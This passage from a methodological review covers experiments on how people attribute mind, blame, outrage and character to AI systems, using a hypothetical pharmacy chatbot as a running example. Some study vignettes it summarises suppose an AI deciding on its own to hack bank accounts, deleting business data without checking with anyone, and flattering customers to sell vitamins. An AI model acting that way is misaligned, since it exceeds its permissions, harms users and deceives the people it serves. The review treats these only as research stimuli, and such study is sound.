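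Researchers can analyze how participants describe a system instead of asking them directly whether it has a mind. This gives participants fewer hints about what the researchers want. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), which includes a study of 1,101 people, analyzes participants' descriptions with a measure called AnthroScore. A language model estimates how likely a human pronoun such as "she" would be in place of the system's name, compared with "it". The method works less well when the researchers have just described the system to participants, because someone who writes "Pellin thinks about the question" may be repeating the researchers' words.

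### How much mind people see to begin with

Ladak and colleagues provide the broadest set of baselines. They had 975 people in the United States rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, using pictures and two-sentence descriptions. Each person rated 13 of the 26. Besides agency and experience, the study measured moral agency and moral patiency with two questions each. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

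| Measure | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Lowest-rated other entity | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy (21.9) | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy (39.4) | Rock (4.0) | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner (4.9) | Jennie (16.9) | Plate (3.6) | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba (23.2) | Tesla Full Self-Driving car (54.6) | Plate (9.3) | 94.3 |
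| Moral patiency | Roomba (18.4) | Jennie (35.9) | Rock (11.7) | 95.4 |

ChatGPT's agency rating was around the middle of those for the AI systems, and its experience rating did not differ significantly from a rock's. Replika, a companion chatbot, scored slightly higher on experience. However, these ratings partly reflect how the systems were described. Participants read that Replika provides "emotional support and empathic interactions", while ChatGPT's description mentioned answering questions and providing information.

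The systems with the most perceived mind did not always get the highest moral ratings. Cicero scored highest on agency, but only two AI systems scored lower on moral agency. Across the AI systems, an extra 10 points of agency went with 2.8 more points of moral agency, and an extra 10 points of experience went with 2.6 more. Agency therefore predicted moral agency only slightly better than experience did, whereas the 2007 survey had paired blame with agency. Experience was the better predictor of moral patiency, with an extra 10 points going with 4.3 more points of patiency, compared with 2.0 for agency. Together, agency and experience accounted for only 11% of the variation in moral agency and 18% in moral patiency.

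Suppose the human-like description raised Pellin's perceived agency by 5 points, more than a quarter of the gap between Jennie and Cicero. Even if the correlation were entirely causal, moral agency would rise by only about 1.4 points out of 100, and a framing experiment would need a very large sample to detect that. If a small experiment finds a much bigger effect on blame, something other than perceived agency is probably contributing.

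Baselines also vary greatly depending on whom researchers ask and how. In July and August 2024, Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 people in the United States to rate ChatGPT from "clearly does not have conscious experiences" (1) to "clearly has conscious experiences" (100). The mean was 21.5, the median was 6, and 43% chose the lowest possible answer. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues got their figure of 75% that summer and early autumn. Their participants came from ten countries, had just talked with the chatbot, and answered on a five-point scale. Any of these differences could matter, so experimenters shouldn't use a baseline from another study in place of a control group.

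### Machines, tools and companions

Chen and colleagues ran the most informative test so far of whether a message about language models changes how much mind people see in them. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI or computing to watch either no video or one that presented the models as machines, as tools or as companions. Everyone then rated current models on the 40 capacities, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable").

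The companion video raised the average rating across all 40 capacities to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups combined. The three kinds of capacity behaved differently:

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02, not significant |

On the separate question about human-likeness, the companion group averaged 2.62 and the others 2.15. The two methods gave consistent results here, unlike in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the video described the models' understanding and empathy as well as their style of conversation.

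The effect remained when Chen and colleagues reran the analysis without the five capacities, out of 40, that the companion video had mentioned. So viewers did more than repeat what the video told them, although overlap between a description and the questions used to check its effect can cause errors in less obvious ways.

A trust question is a poor substitute for a measure of perceived mind, because people can see more mind in a model and trust it less. The companion group gave the models higher cognitive ratings than the tool group did but trusted their outputs less. A study by Colombatto and colleagues may help explain this. Participants answered questions about countries' populations and could change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Those who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who saw more capacity for experience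 took it slightly less often. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, also reports that giving a chatbot human-like tasks made people see more mind in it but trust it less.

### The same videos nine months later

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants in August 2025, by which time people's opinions of AI could easily have changed. The companion video still led people to attribute more mind to AI, and the researchers found no evidence that its effect had changed. But across the groups, ratings of the cognitive capacities that both studies measured had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22, even though the models had improved. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology.

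The second study is a narrower replication than it looks, because it used only 10 of the 40 capacities, five cognitive and five "emotional". The five emotional ones were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness. Chen and colleagues reasonably chose capacities that seemed relevant to how people use AI, but this left out happiness and every other feeling. Only the first study provides evidence that the companion message makes people see more feeling in language models.

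The second study also tested behavior. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more people have been to the surface of the moon or the bottom of the Mariana Trench. With each question they saw an answer from Theta, an invented language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves partway through. The researchers measured reliance by how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

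The videos made little difference overall. Agreement with Theta ranged from 74.4% in the tool group to 76.6% in the companion group, and the differences between groups were not significant. The one exception was how participants responded to contradictions. Overall, they agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its answer was consistent and 62% when it wasn't, but among those who had watched the machine video, agreement fell further, from 87% to 57%. A message can evidently change what people say about a model's mind without much changing how they use its answers, at least for trivia that few of them care about.

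Half of the participants rated Theta's kind of technology before the questions and half afterwards, so the study could also test whether using a model's answers changes how much mind people see in the technology. Over all the groups, it found no such change. When the researchers looked at each group separately, people who rated after the task gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated before it, both among those who had watched the companion video (5.41 against 5.83) and among those who had watched the tool video (4.79 against 5.33). A few self-contradictory answers could plausibly make people think less of a model's reasoning. But the companion result only just reached significance (p = 0.042), and Chen and colleagues had not specified in advance exactly how they would do this analysis, so the finding needs replicating.

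In other experiments, researchers have to decide when to ask participants about Pellin's mind. If participants first read how Pellin sent a customer to hospital, the accident may change how intelligent Pellin seems, and the check would then no longer measure the effect of the description alone. If they rate Pellin's mind first, the questions may reveal what the study is about. Randomizing the order, as both Chen and colleagues and Colombatto and colleagues did, lets researchers test whether the order matters. A separate group that reads the description and rates Pellin's mind, but never reads about the accident, would avoid both problems, but it would require more participants.

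### Shifts near the bottom of the scale

The physiological ratings in Chen and colleagues' first study show a clear floor effect, averaging 1.12 on a scale that starts at 1. If participants had used only the bottom two points, 88% of the ratings would have been 1. The companion video may plausibly have had no effect on whether people think a language model can feel tired. But the ratings had almost no room to fall, and a small rise in people's willingness to consider the idea might not have moved anyone from 1 to 2.

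The emotional ratings were a little higher, and the companion video raised them from 1.62 to 2.15. Because Chen and colleagues assigned the videos at random, this is good evidence that the video changed people's answers. It does not show that the typical viewer came to believe that language models have emotions or intentions, since the average was still far below the midpoint of 4. On a scale from "not at all capable" to "highly capable", a participant who answers 2 may think that a model has a trace of the capacity, or that it almost certainly has none but the possibility can't be ruled out.

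Very different changes in opinion could also produce the same averages. The mean would rise by about 0.53 if roughly half of the viewers each moved up one point, or if roughly one in ten jumped from 1 to 6 and nobody else moved. In the first case, the video would have made many people slightly less dismissive. In the second, it would have convinced a minority that language models have rich mental lives, which would matter far more for questions about emotional dependence or moral concern. Readers can tell these cases apart only if researchers report how many people chose each answer. In Colombatto and colleagues' data, for example, the average consciousness rating of 21.5 describes neither the 43% at the very bottom of the scale nor the people who gave high ratings.

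Percentage increases don't mean much here, because nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. They also depend on the starting point. The companion video raised emotional ratings by about a third if measured from zero (2.15 against 1.62), but by 85% if measured from 1, where the scale starts. Chen and colleagues' main analysis treats the steps as equal. They acknowledge that another method, ordinal regression, does not need this assumption, but argue that the assumption matters less on a scale with many points. That argument is weaker when ratings are near the bottom of the scale, because participants may be using only two or three of the seven points.

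A floor can also make d misleading, because ratings that bunch together have a small standard deviation. Suppose that 10% of one group and 30% of another rate Pellin's capacity for pain at 2, and everyone else rates it at 1. The means are 1.1 and 1.3, and d is about 0.5, conventionally a medium effect, even though nobody in either group thinks Pellin has more than a very slight capacity for pain.

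Floor effects also bias comparisons between descriptions. If people already rate Pellin's capacity to feel near zero, a mechanical description can hardly lower that rating, so an experimenter might conclude that only human-like wording has an effect. Ratings of cognitive capacities allow a fairer comparison because they can rise or fall. In Chen and colleagues' study, the average cognitive ratings in the other three groups had plenty of room to fall, but the machine and tool videos still did not reliably lower people's overall attributions of mind.

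Questions on which people disagree will help more than a finer scale alone, since people who are sure that a chatbot feels nothing will choose the lowest number on any scale. A question that nearly everyone answers the same way can't distinguish one person from another. Ruijten and colleagues' scale for robots, described in HRI Scale Database's *Anthropomorphism Rasch* (2024), orders human-like characteristics by how likely people are to ascribe them to a robot. Someone who ascribes one of the less likely characteristics to a robot will usually ascribe the more likely ones too.

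A pretest can establish a similar order for Pellin. Nearly everyone will probably agree that it can do computations and deny that it can feel tired, so the most useful questions will fall between these, perhaps about whether it understands a customer's problem or has intentions. One question about tiredness may still be worth keeping. It will do little to measure the effect of the wording, but a participant who rates Pellin's capacity for tiredness at 7 may not be reading the questions.

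## Measuring blame when the system does harm

A human-like description of Pellin may change whom people blame when its wrong answer puts a customer in hospital. The usual hypothesis has three steps. First, the description leads people to see more of a mind in the chatbot. Second, this makes the chatbot seem a fit target for blame, because people think it could have known better. Third, they may then blame the pharmacy and the developers less, which would make the chatbot a scapegoat.

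There is good evidence that descriptions can raise perceived mind. Besides the companion video, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 people that described an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Calling the AI sentient raised its perceived mind more than calling it autonomous did. It also made the AI seem more autonomous. A writer who gives Pellin feelings may also make readers think it acts on its own, which could itself affect blame.

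Seeing a mind in a chatbot might lead people to blame it in several ways. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses Malle and colleagues' Path Model of Blame. In this model, blame for an unintended harm depends on whether someone caused it, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to prevent it. A chatbot that seems to understand medicines may seem more able to prevent a dangerous mistake.

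Scapegoating is the most practically important step. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center left nearly all of its more than 1,300 resident physicians out of an early round of Covid vaccinations, and its leaders attributed this to "very complex algorithms". *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) uses the case to show how an organization could deflect blame onto software. Freire and colleagues warn that companies could do the same by blaming their AI "agent".

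### A car called Iris

An early experiment on machines and blame found an effect in the opposite direction. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some drove a car that could steer and control its own speed, and others had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated Iris's mental capacities at 7.30, the unnamed self-driving car's at 5.86 and the ordinary car's at 2.63.

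During a later drive, another car pulled out and hit the participant's car. Participants blamed Iris less than the unnamed self-driving car (d = 0.44), as the researchers had predicted. They reasoned that a car with a mind would seem more competent, and that people blame the other party when someone hits a competent driver. But the other driver was clearly at fault in this collision. If the self-driving car had caused the accident, participants might have blamed Iris more than the unnamed car.

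The experiment couldn't test scapegoating, because the blame score averaged six answers about the responsibility and punishment of the car, its engineers and the company behind it. If people had shifted blame from the company to the car, the average could have stayed the same. To test for scapegoating, an experimenter needs a separate blame score for each party.

### Joo's three studies

Joo measured blame for each party separately. The data come from January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so participants probably had less experience talking to AI systems than people do now.

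In Study 1, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents. In one, an AI called Mia labeled photos of a man's African American friends as gorillas. Participants rated the AI's mind on a seven-point scale and then divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties. On average, they gave the programmer 40.5%, the company 34.8%, the government 16.9% and the AI 7.8%.

Each extra point of perceived mind went with 3.8 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company. Perceived experience predicted the AI's share more strongly than perceived agency did, whereas agency was the stronger predictor of punishment in the 2007 survey. These results are correlational, and people who wanted to blame an AI may have credited it with intentions to justify doing so.

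In Study 2, Joo varied how the AI was described. In one story, a university's AI gave high-status people priority for Covid vaccines. In the other, an AI censored important news. The human-like version of the vaccine story introduced the AI as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee, reading and hiking and has a dog. The control version had no such details. Because of a technical problem, some of the 163 participants judged one story and others judged two.

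This time, participants rated how much each party was at fault, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The AI scored 3.03 with the human-like description and 2.36 without it (p = .02). The company's score also rose, from 5.63 to 6.04, though not significantly. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, so the result is evidence against any sizable scapegoating effect in this experiment.

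It isn't obvious why owning a dog should make an AI more blameworthy. The descriptions also had different grammatical subjects. In one version "Tay determined the order" of vaccination, and in the other people used a program to determine it. The name may also have mattered, because a Microsoft chatbot called Tay became notorious for racist posts in 2016.

In these stories, only the AI was clearly shown acting, which could have drawn blame to it. In Study 3, Joo therefore gave each party a role. A company called Videy funded an AI for children's videos, a programmer called Hana developed it, and the algorithm and an AI management team made the final decisions about which videos were safe. A three-year-old then repeatedly watched a violent cartoon. In the human-like version, the AI was called Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar and can make intentional decisions. The last detail nearly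 repeats one of the questions in the manipulation check.

The 101 participants divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties:

| Party | Human-like description | Control | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10.2% | 5.8% | +4.4 |
| AI management team | 30.1% | 31.0% | −0.9 |
| Programmer | 25.4% | 22.5% | +2.8 |
| Company | 23.2% | 29.5% | −6.3 |
| Government | 11.1% | 11.2% | −0.1 |

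Joo reports that the AI's share rose (p = .04) and the company's fell (p = .045), but both p-values come from one-sided tests. A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction as evidence, which halves the p-value when the result goes that way. The two-sided p-values are about .085 for the AI (t = 1.74, 99 degrees of freedom) and about .09 for the company (t = −1.72), so neither result is significant at the usual two-sided standard of .05.

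A one-sided test is defensible for the AI, because Joo had predicted a rise and the earlier studies had found one. It is harder to defend for the company, because Joo had predicted that one of the four other parties would receive less blame, but not which one. Study 1 had pointed to the company, but Study 2 had not. The estimated change in the AI's share is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.6 percentage points to a rise of about 9.4.

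### Rating blame and dividing it

Joo found evidence of scapegoating only in the studies where participants divided 100% among the parties. Joo suggests that the free ratings in Study 2 may have made it harder for people to distinguish the parties' roles. Arithmetic may also explain part of the difference, because when shares must add up to 100%, a larger share for the AI means a smaller share for someone else, even if nobody is less angry with the company.

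The averages from Study 2 show how this can happen. The table converts them into shares by subtracting 1 from each rating, so that "not at all" counts as zero, and dividing the result by the total for all four parties.

| Party | Rating, control | Rating, human-like | Implied share, control | Implied share, human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 32.3% | 31.2% |
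| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 27.2% | 25.7% |

The programmer, the company and the government all received higher ratings with the human-like description, but their implied shares of the blame fell. An experimenter who had collected only shares would have seen the company's blame fall, even though its rating rose. Converting the ratings to shares is only an illustration, because people may not divide blame in proportion to their ratings. The company's implied share also fell by much less than in Study 3.

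Asking participants to divide blame among the parties is useful when the total is fixed, as when a court splits the cost of an injury. Separate ratings for each party are better for predicting a boycott or support for regulation, since people can be very angry with a company and an AI at once. Rankings, which Hou and colleagues used, have the same weakness as dividing blame, because one party can move up only if another moves down.

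Blame ratings can show blame shifting between parties even when they don't have to add up to a fixed total. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado told participants about a user who asks an AI to make money and an AI that decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the user's blame at 49.7 out of 100. When the story split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, the user's rating was 28.2. The two groups came from separate experiments, so other differences could have contributed, but a drop of more than 20 points suggests that such ratings can detect a shift in blame.

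Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. Blame may therefore shift more easily from one person to another than between people and an AI. To make the AI a scapegoat, a human-like description would have to shift blame from people to the AI, which may be harder.

Another problem with asking people to divide fault is that an AI can't pay compensation. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. They then explained to everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

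When the AI was removed from the list, the company often did not take on its share of the blame. One participant had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Afterwards, they gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The victim, the user or both received noticeably more blame in 71 of the 97 divisions that had blamed the AI. Some increase is expected when three parties split what four had split, but in 26 of the 95 cases where the comparison was possible, the victim or user gained more than proportional rescaling would give them. No group repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may have happened because participants reconsidered their answers.

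Nguyen and colleagues found only weak correlations between blaming the AI and perceiving agency (0.12) or experience (0.11) in AI, and neither differed reliably from zero. Joo's correlations were 0.36 and 0.39. The results may differ because Joo asked about the mind of the AI in the story, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants use in daily life. Two thirds of Nguyen and colleagues' participants also rated AI's capacity for both pain and pleasure at zero, which left little variation to correlate with blame.

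For Pellin, an experimenter could ask participants to rate each party separately and only then to divide the blame. The experimenter could also leave Pellin off the list for a random half of the participants. If the pharmacy's rating is lower when Pellin is on the list, being able to blame the chatbot is reducing the blame given to the pharmacy. To test the scapegoating hypothesis, the experimenter would need to do this with both descriptions and check whether the reduction is larger with the human-like one.

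### Wording that makes the AI the actor

Petersen and Almor tried to change how responsible a system seemed through the grammar used to describe it, without giving it hobbies or a human body. Students read about Dr. A.I., a system whose medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, a recommendation appeared through Dr. A.I. The agent version also said it "tried" to give accurate advice, based on "what it knew".

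The descriptions therefore differed in more than grammar. Only the agent version mentioned an error, for example, which names a fault as well as an actor. The researchers recruited 157 students and kept the 122 who finished and could recall the story adequately. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from 1 to 100:

| Party | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
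| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages barely differ, and the small difference for the company is the opposite of what the scapegoating hypothesis predicts. Petersen and Almor rightly warn that averages are a poor summary here, because many answers about the AI clustered at the bottom, middle and top of the scale. They used a statistical model suited to such data and included participants' ratings of their own experience with AI. In this model, students with less experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version than in the instrument version, but more experienced students did not (p = .032 for the interaction).

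Petersen and Almor think that people with little understanding of AI adopt whatever picture of it the wording suggests. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how much of a mind students thought Dr. A.I. had, so it can't show that perceived mind caused the effect. The p-value of .032 also comes from the best-fitting of several models, which makes it weaker evidence. The median self-rating for experience was 10 out of 100, so even the "more experienced" students weren't experts.

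Their conclusion about the company is harder to accept. They report that the agent version led everyone to hold the company less responsible, and that the effect was stronger for experienced students. But the printed results for the wording and for its interaction with experience have opposite signs, which normally means the effect weakens or reverses as experience increases. Unless there is a misprint, these results don't support the interpretation, and neither do the raw averages.

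Later work gives more reason to think that wording affects how much responsibility people assign to the AI itself. Petersen (2025), in *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, finds that agentive wording can increase this responsibility for both good and bad outcomes. In eye-tracking experiments, the wording also helped readers process sentences that paired an AI with a verb normally used for living things. Since credit rises along with blame, the wording may mainly make the AI seem a more important cause of the outcome.

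### Outrage at a biased algorithm

People can be outraged by an act without deciding how much blame the actor deserves. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) studied outrage in eight main experiments, mostly about a technology company that hired almost no women. In one version a human specialist gave women's applications lower ratings, and in another an algorithm did.

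In the second study, with 770 people, outrage averaged 73.4 out of 100 when a human discriminated and 61.1 when an algorithm did. Participants also saw less prejudice in the algorithm (59.4 against 74.7). The researchers concluded that people are less outraged by an algorithm because they doubt it has a prejudiced motive. If so, an algorithm that seems more human should provoke more outrage.

Their seventh study tested this with 737 people. The human-like description said that the algorithm forms opinions, develops tastes and picks the people it likes. The machine-like description called it a tool that calculates which features predict good performance. The manipulation worked well, but outrage did not change:

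| Rating from 0 to 100 | Human-like description | Machine-like description |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 40.2 | 19.9 |
| Prejudiced motivation | 59.8 | 46.4 |
| Moral outrage | 51.8 | 52.1 |

Bigman and colleagues propose that two effects canceled out. Seeing more prejudice made people angrier, while something else about the human-like algorithm, perhaps greater trust or willingness to forgive, made them less angry. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, fits this account. But the researchers randomized only the description. People who were already angry may have been readier to call the algorithm sexist, in which case the analysis would overestimate how much perceived prejudice adds to outrage. Because the two estimated effects must add up to the total effect, which was near zero, any overestimate of one would create an equally large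 effect in the other direction.

The questions about outrage concerned the discriminatory acts, so we can't tell from the answers whom participants blamed. Other studies in the series asked about the company. In the eighth, 225 men considered the company more liable when a human had discriminated (66.6) than when an algorithm had (49.1). But the question was about intentional discrimination, so people who saw no prejudice in an algorithm had a simple reason to find the company less liable. In the third, after the discrimination came to light, the company that used an algorithm caused slightly more outrage (64.5) than the one that used a human (60.2), but the difference was not significant.

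Participants were also more outraged by the same discrimination when the algorithm's programmers worked for a company known for sexism than when they worked for an egalitarian one (5.83 versus 4.96 on a seven-point scale).

These results suggest an alternative to the scapegoating hypothesis. If a company is blamed less because its algorithm seems mindless, a more human-like description could make people blame the company more. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found something similar in *When Algorithms Fail*. Consumers were less forgiving of a brand when its failing algorithm had human-like features. The company's higher rating in Joo's second study is also consistent with this explanation, but it is very weak evidence.

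How people assign blame may depend on whether they think of the AI as an independent actor or as something like an employee. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors expressed both views. One gave an AI 65% of the fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first" and assigned its company no separate blame. Another wrote that an AI "can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". A description that stresses Pellin's independence could therefore shift blame away from the pharmacy, while one that presents Pellin as a member of staff could shift blame towards it, even if both make Pellin seem equally human.

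### The same wrong by a person and by an AI

Comparing an AI with a person who does the same thing suggests how far a human-like description might shift blame. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, took real reports of moral wrongs by AIs and wrote nearly identical versions with a human wrongdoer. Participants judged the humans' behavior as more wrong, intentional and blameworthy than the AIs'. Showing people both versions made no significant difference. In their explanations, participants often said the AIs were programmed and so did not intend the result.

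The size of the gap depends on how much choice the wrongdoer has. Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles in their bank-hacking story, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out. The table shows average blame for the one who did the hacking, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Instruction | Human hacker | AI hacker |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Make money, with the method left open | 93.9 | 73.8 |

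Following orders excused the AI much more than it excused the human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse. Letting the AI choose its method raised its blame by about 26 points, but letting it choose its goal as well added nothing (73.2). Tay's biography in Joo's second study raised the AI's blame by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, or about 11% of the range. A small unintended difference in how much freedom two descriptions give a chatbot could therefore easily outweigh the effect of making it sound human.

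People sometimes judge an AI more harshly than a human. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), participants rated what an AI did in a dilemma as less moral than what a human did (53.1 against 61.7 out of 100), but not as significantly more wrong or less permissible. The result can evidently depend on whether participants are asked how moral or how wrong an act is, so neither question is a safe substitute for asking about blame.

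Replacing an AI with a person also changes much more than perceived mind. A person has legal duties, can lose a job and can suffer punishment. The 20-to-40-point gap between human and AI hackers is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of a human-like description. Someone who reads that Pellin "thinks about" a question still knows that Pellin is a chatbot, so the effect on blame is likely to be much smaller.

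## Measuring judgments of honesty, warmth and virtue

People can blame Pellin for a wrong answer without saying what they think of its character. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) draws on three traditions in ethics to separate causing something bad, doing something bad and being bad. Blame concerns the first two, while a character judgment concerns what the chatbot is like, and therefore what people expect from it next time.

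A chatbot can seem to have a bad character without having harmed anyone. If Pellin flatters customers to sell them vitamins, there may be little to blame it for, but a customer who notices may decide it is dishonest. Participants can rate a chatbot's character as soon as they have read its description, so an experimenter can test whether wording affects these ratings without describing an incident, as questions about blame require.

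People use character words for software. One of the 28 people Banks interviewed complained that Microsoft's Copilot kept appearing where they didn't want it, and called it "very needy". That may be a judgment of Copilot's character or just a vivid complaint about where it appears.

### Virtue and vice in machines

In *Artificial virtue*, Gamez, Shank and colleagues (2020) tested whether people ascribe virtue or vice to machines. Participants read about a human or an AI that behaved well or badly in matters of truth, justice, fear, wealth or honor, then judged how virtuous or vicious the human or AI was. They ascribed both virtue and vice to AIs, but more weakly than to humans.

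Two further experiments, with 613 and 584 people, found the same gap. *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, North and colleagues, 2021) attributes the gap to perceived mind, and more to perceived experience than to perceived agency. That is a little surprising for honesty, which seems closer to agency. The researchers randomized whether the actor was a human or an AI and whether it behaved well or badly, but not how much of a mind participants saw in it, so other differences between humans and AIs could explain the gap.

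If their explanation is right, human-like wording should make a well-behaved chatbot seem more virtuous and a badly behaved one more vicious. An experimenter who averaged the two judgments could then find no effect, even though the wording had changed both. It is safer to include both good and bad behavior and analyze them separately.

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told each participant that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then had them talk to it. People who perceived a caring motive found the chatbot more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. These effects were stronger with a more sophisticated AI model.

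This was an early sign that a statement about a chatbot's motives can affect how people judge its character. But a manipulative chatbot and a caring one both have motives, so they differ in kindness, not in how human-like they are. It is also unclear whether people took "trustworthy" to mean honest, well-meaning or simply good at answering questions.

### Why honesty, warmth and competence need separate scales

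When people assess a stranger, they want to know whether the stranger intends to harm them and whether the stranger could do so. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* connects the first concern to morality or warmth and the second to competence, two broad dimensions that psychologists have found in social judgment.

For chatbots, it also makes sense to separate morality from warmth, as Ischen and colleagues' factor analysis did. Suppose one version of Pellin asks customers kindly about their children but conceals that the pharmacy has recalled a medicine, while another bluntly tells them about the recall and nothing else. A scale that combined morality and warmth might give both versions the same middling score, even though only the second is honest.

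Honesty is also easy to confuse with competence, because chatbots often say false things without any obvious reason to deceive. In Banks's scenario for dishonesty, an AI helping someone plan a vacation in Hawaii tells them about a hotel inside a volcano and a rare species of flying dog. Some readers will call this lying, while others will think the AI is broken. Both groups would probably rate it low on trustworthiness, but only the first has judged its honesty. Experimenters can separate the two interpretations by asking participants whether they think the chatbot knew its statement was false and whether it meant to mislead.

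Tone makes it harder to separate judgments of honesty from judgments of competence. One of Banks's interviewees had asked a chatbot how to jump-start a car. It didn't say which way to connect the cables or that one of the cars had to be turned on, but it "sounded really confident". The missing steps suggest incompetence, while the confidence is closer to dishonesty, at least if people expect an honest adviser to admit uncertainty.

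Existing scales don't always keep these traits apart. Plagge and Jucks (2025), in *Just Like a Human?*, measured warmth by asking how friendly, benevolent, trustworthy, warm and sincere a chatbot seemed. Sincerity is a form of honesty. Their second scale also measured benevolence, by asking how considerate, ethical, responsible and moral the chatbot was. The two scores correlated at .51. Plagge and Jucks recommend that future studies measure only warmth, which would remove the duplication. An experiment on honesty, however, would do better to keep two scales and move "sincere" and "trustworthy" out of the warmth scale.

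Questions about "morality" can also measure an ability rather than a virtue. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, surveyed 758 people who imagined asking a language model for advice on moral dilemmas. They used "perceived morality" to mean the model's perceived ability to tell right from wrong. A cruel person can have that ability, so a high score doesn't mean that people think the model is good.

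In that survey, people who found the models more human-like also rated their moral ability more highly, but only to the extent that they saw more agency in them. Likeability and intelligence were directly associated with higher moral ratings and had no significant link to agency. The survey can't establish causes, but it suggests that people may credit a chatbot with good moral judgment partly because they like it. Any experiment on character could therefore easily include a question about how much participants like the chatbot.

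### Describing a chatbot as kind or as human-like

Plagge and Jucks varied kindness and human-likeness separately, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not do. They had 307 students in Germany read about a prototype chatbot for academic advising. In the human-like version, the chatbot was called Ellie, was "specially trained" to answer questions, and based its responses on inferences and "her own assumptions". In the technical version, it was called E.L.L.I.E., was "specially modeled" to answer questions, and based its outputs on algorithms and probabilities. The two versions differed in 49 of about 246 words.

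Half of the students in each group also read that the chatbot was friendly, with an "empathetic, warm, and trustworthy personality". These kindness cues were only 36 to 38 words long. The table gives the average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Description | Warmth | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like, no kindness cues | 4.93 | 4.29 |
| Technical, no kindness cues | 4.78 | 4.54 |
| Human-like, kindness cues | 5.54 | 4.89 |
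| Technical, kindness cues | 5.54 | 4.87 |

The kindness cues raised warmth by about 0.7 points and benevolence by almost 0.5. The human-like wording had no significant effect on either, and it did not make the kindness cues work better. The 95% confidence interval for the wording's effect on warmth runs from about −0.1 to 0.3 points, so any increase in warmth was probably less than half that from the kindness cues.

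The effect of kindness is partly circular, because students who have just read that a chatbot is friendly, warm and trustworthy can agree that it is without inferring anything. But the cues also changed answers to questions the description hadn't covered. Students placed the kind chatbot nearer the positive end of pairs such as "generous" and "ungenerous" or "happy" and "unhappy".

Plagge and Jucks based part of their questionnaire on a 1946 experiment by Solomon Asch, in which calling a person "warm" improved people's whole impression of them. Students rated the chatbot on seven adjectives, including "warm", "intelligent", "skillful" and "practical". The results fit Asch's only partly, because the kindness cues raised the rating for "warm" by 0.93 points but did not significantly raise any other. The students could evidently think a chatbot kinder without thinking it more capable, which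 is a good reason to measure warmth and competence separately.

The technical description may not have been technical enough to test human-like wording fairly. It kept the female name, spelled as an acronym, and included one sentence in which "she" answers in a warmhearted manner. Plagge and Jucks asked students which kind of description they had read, but not how much of a mind they saw in the chatbot. The human-like version may therefore not have changed how much of a mind they saw.

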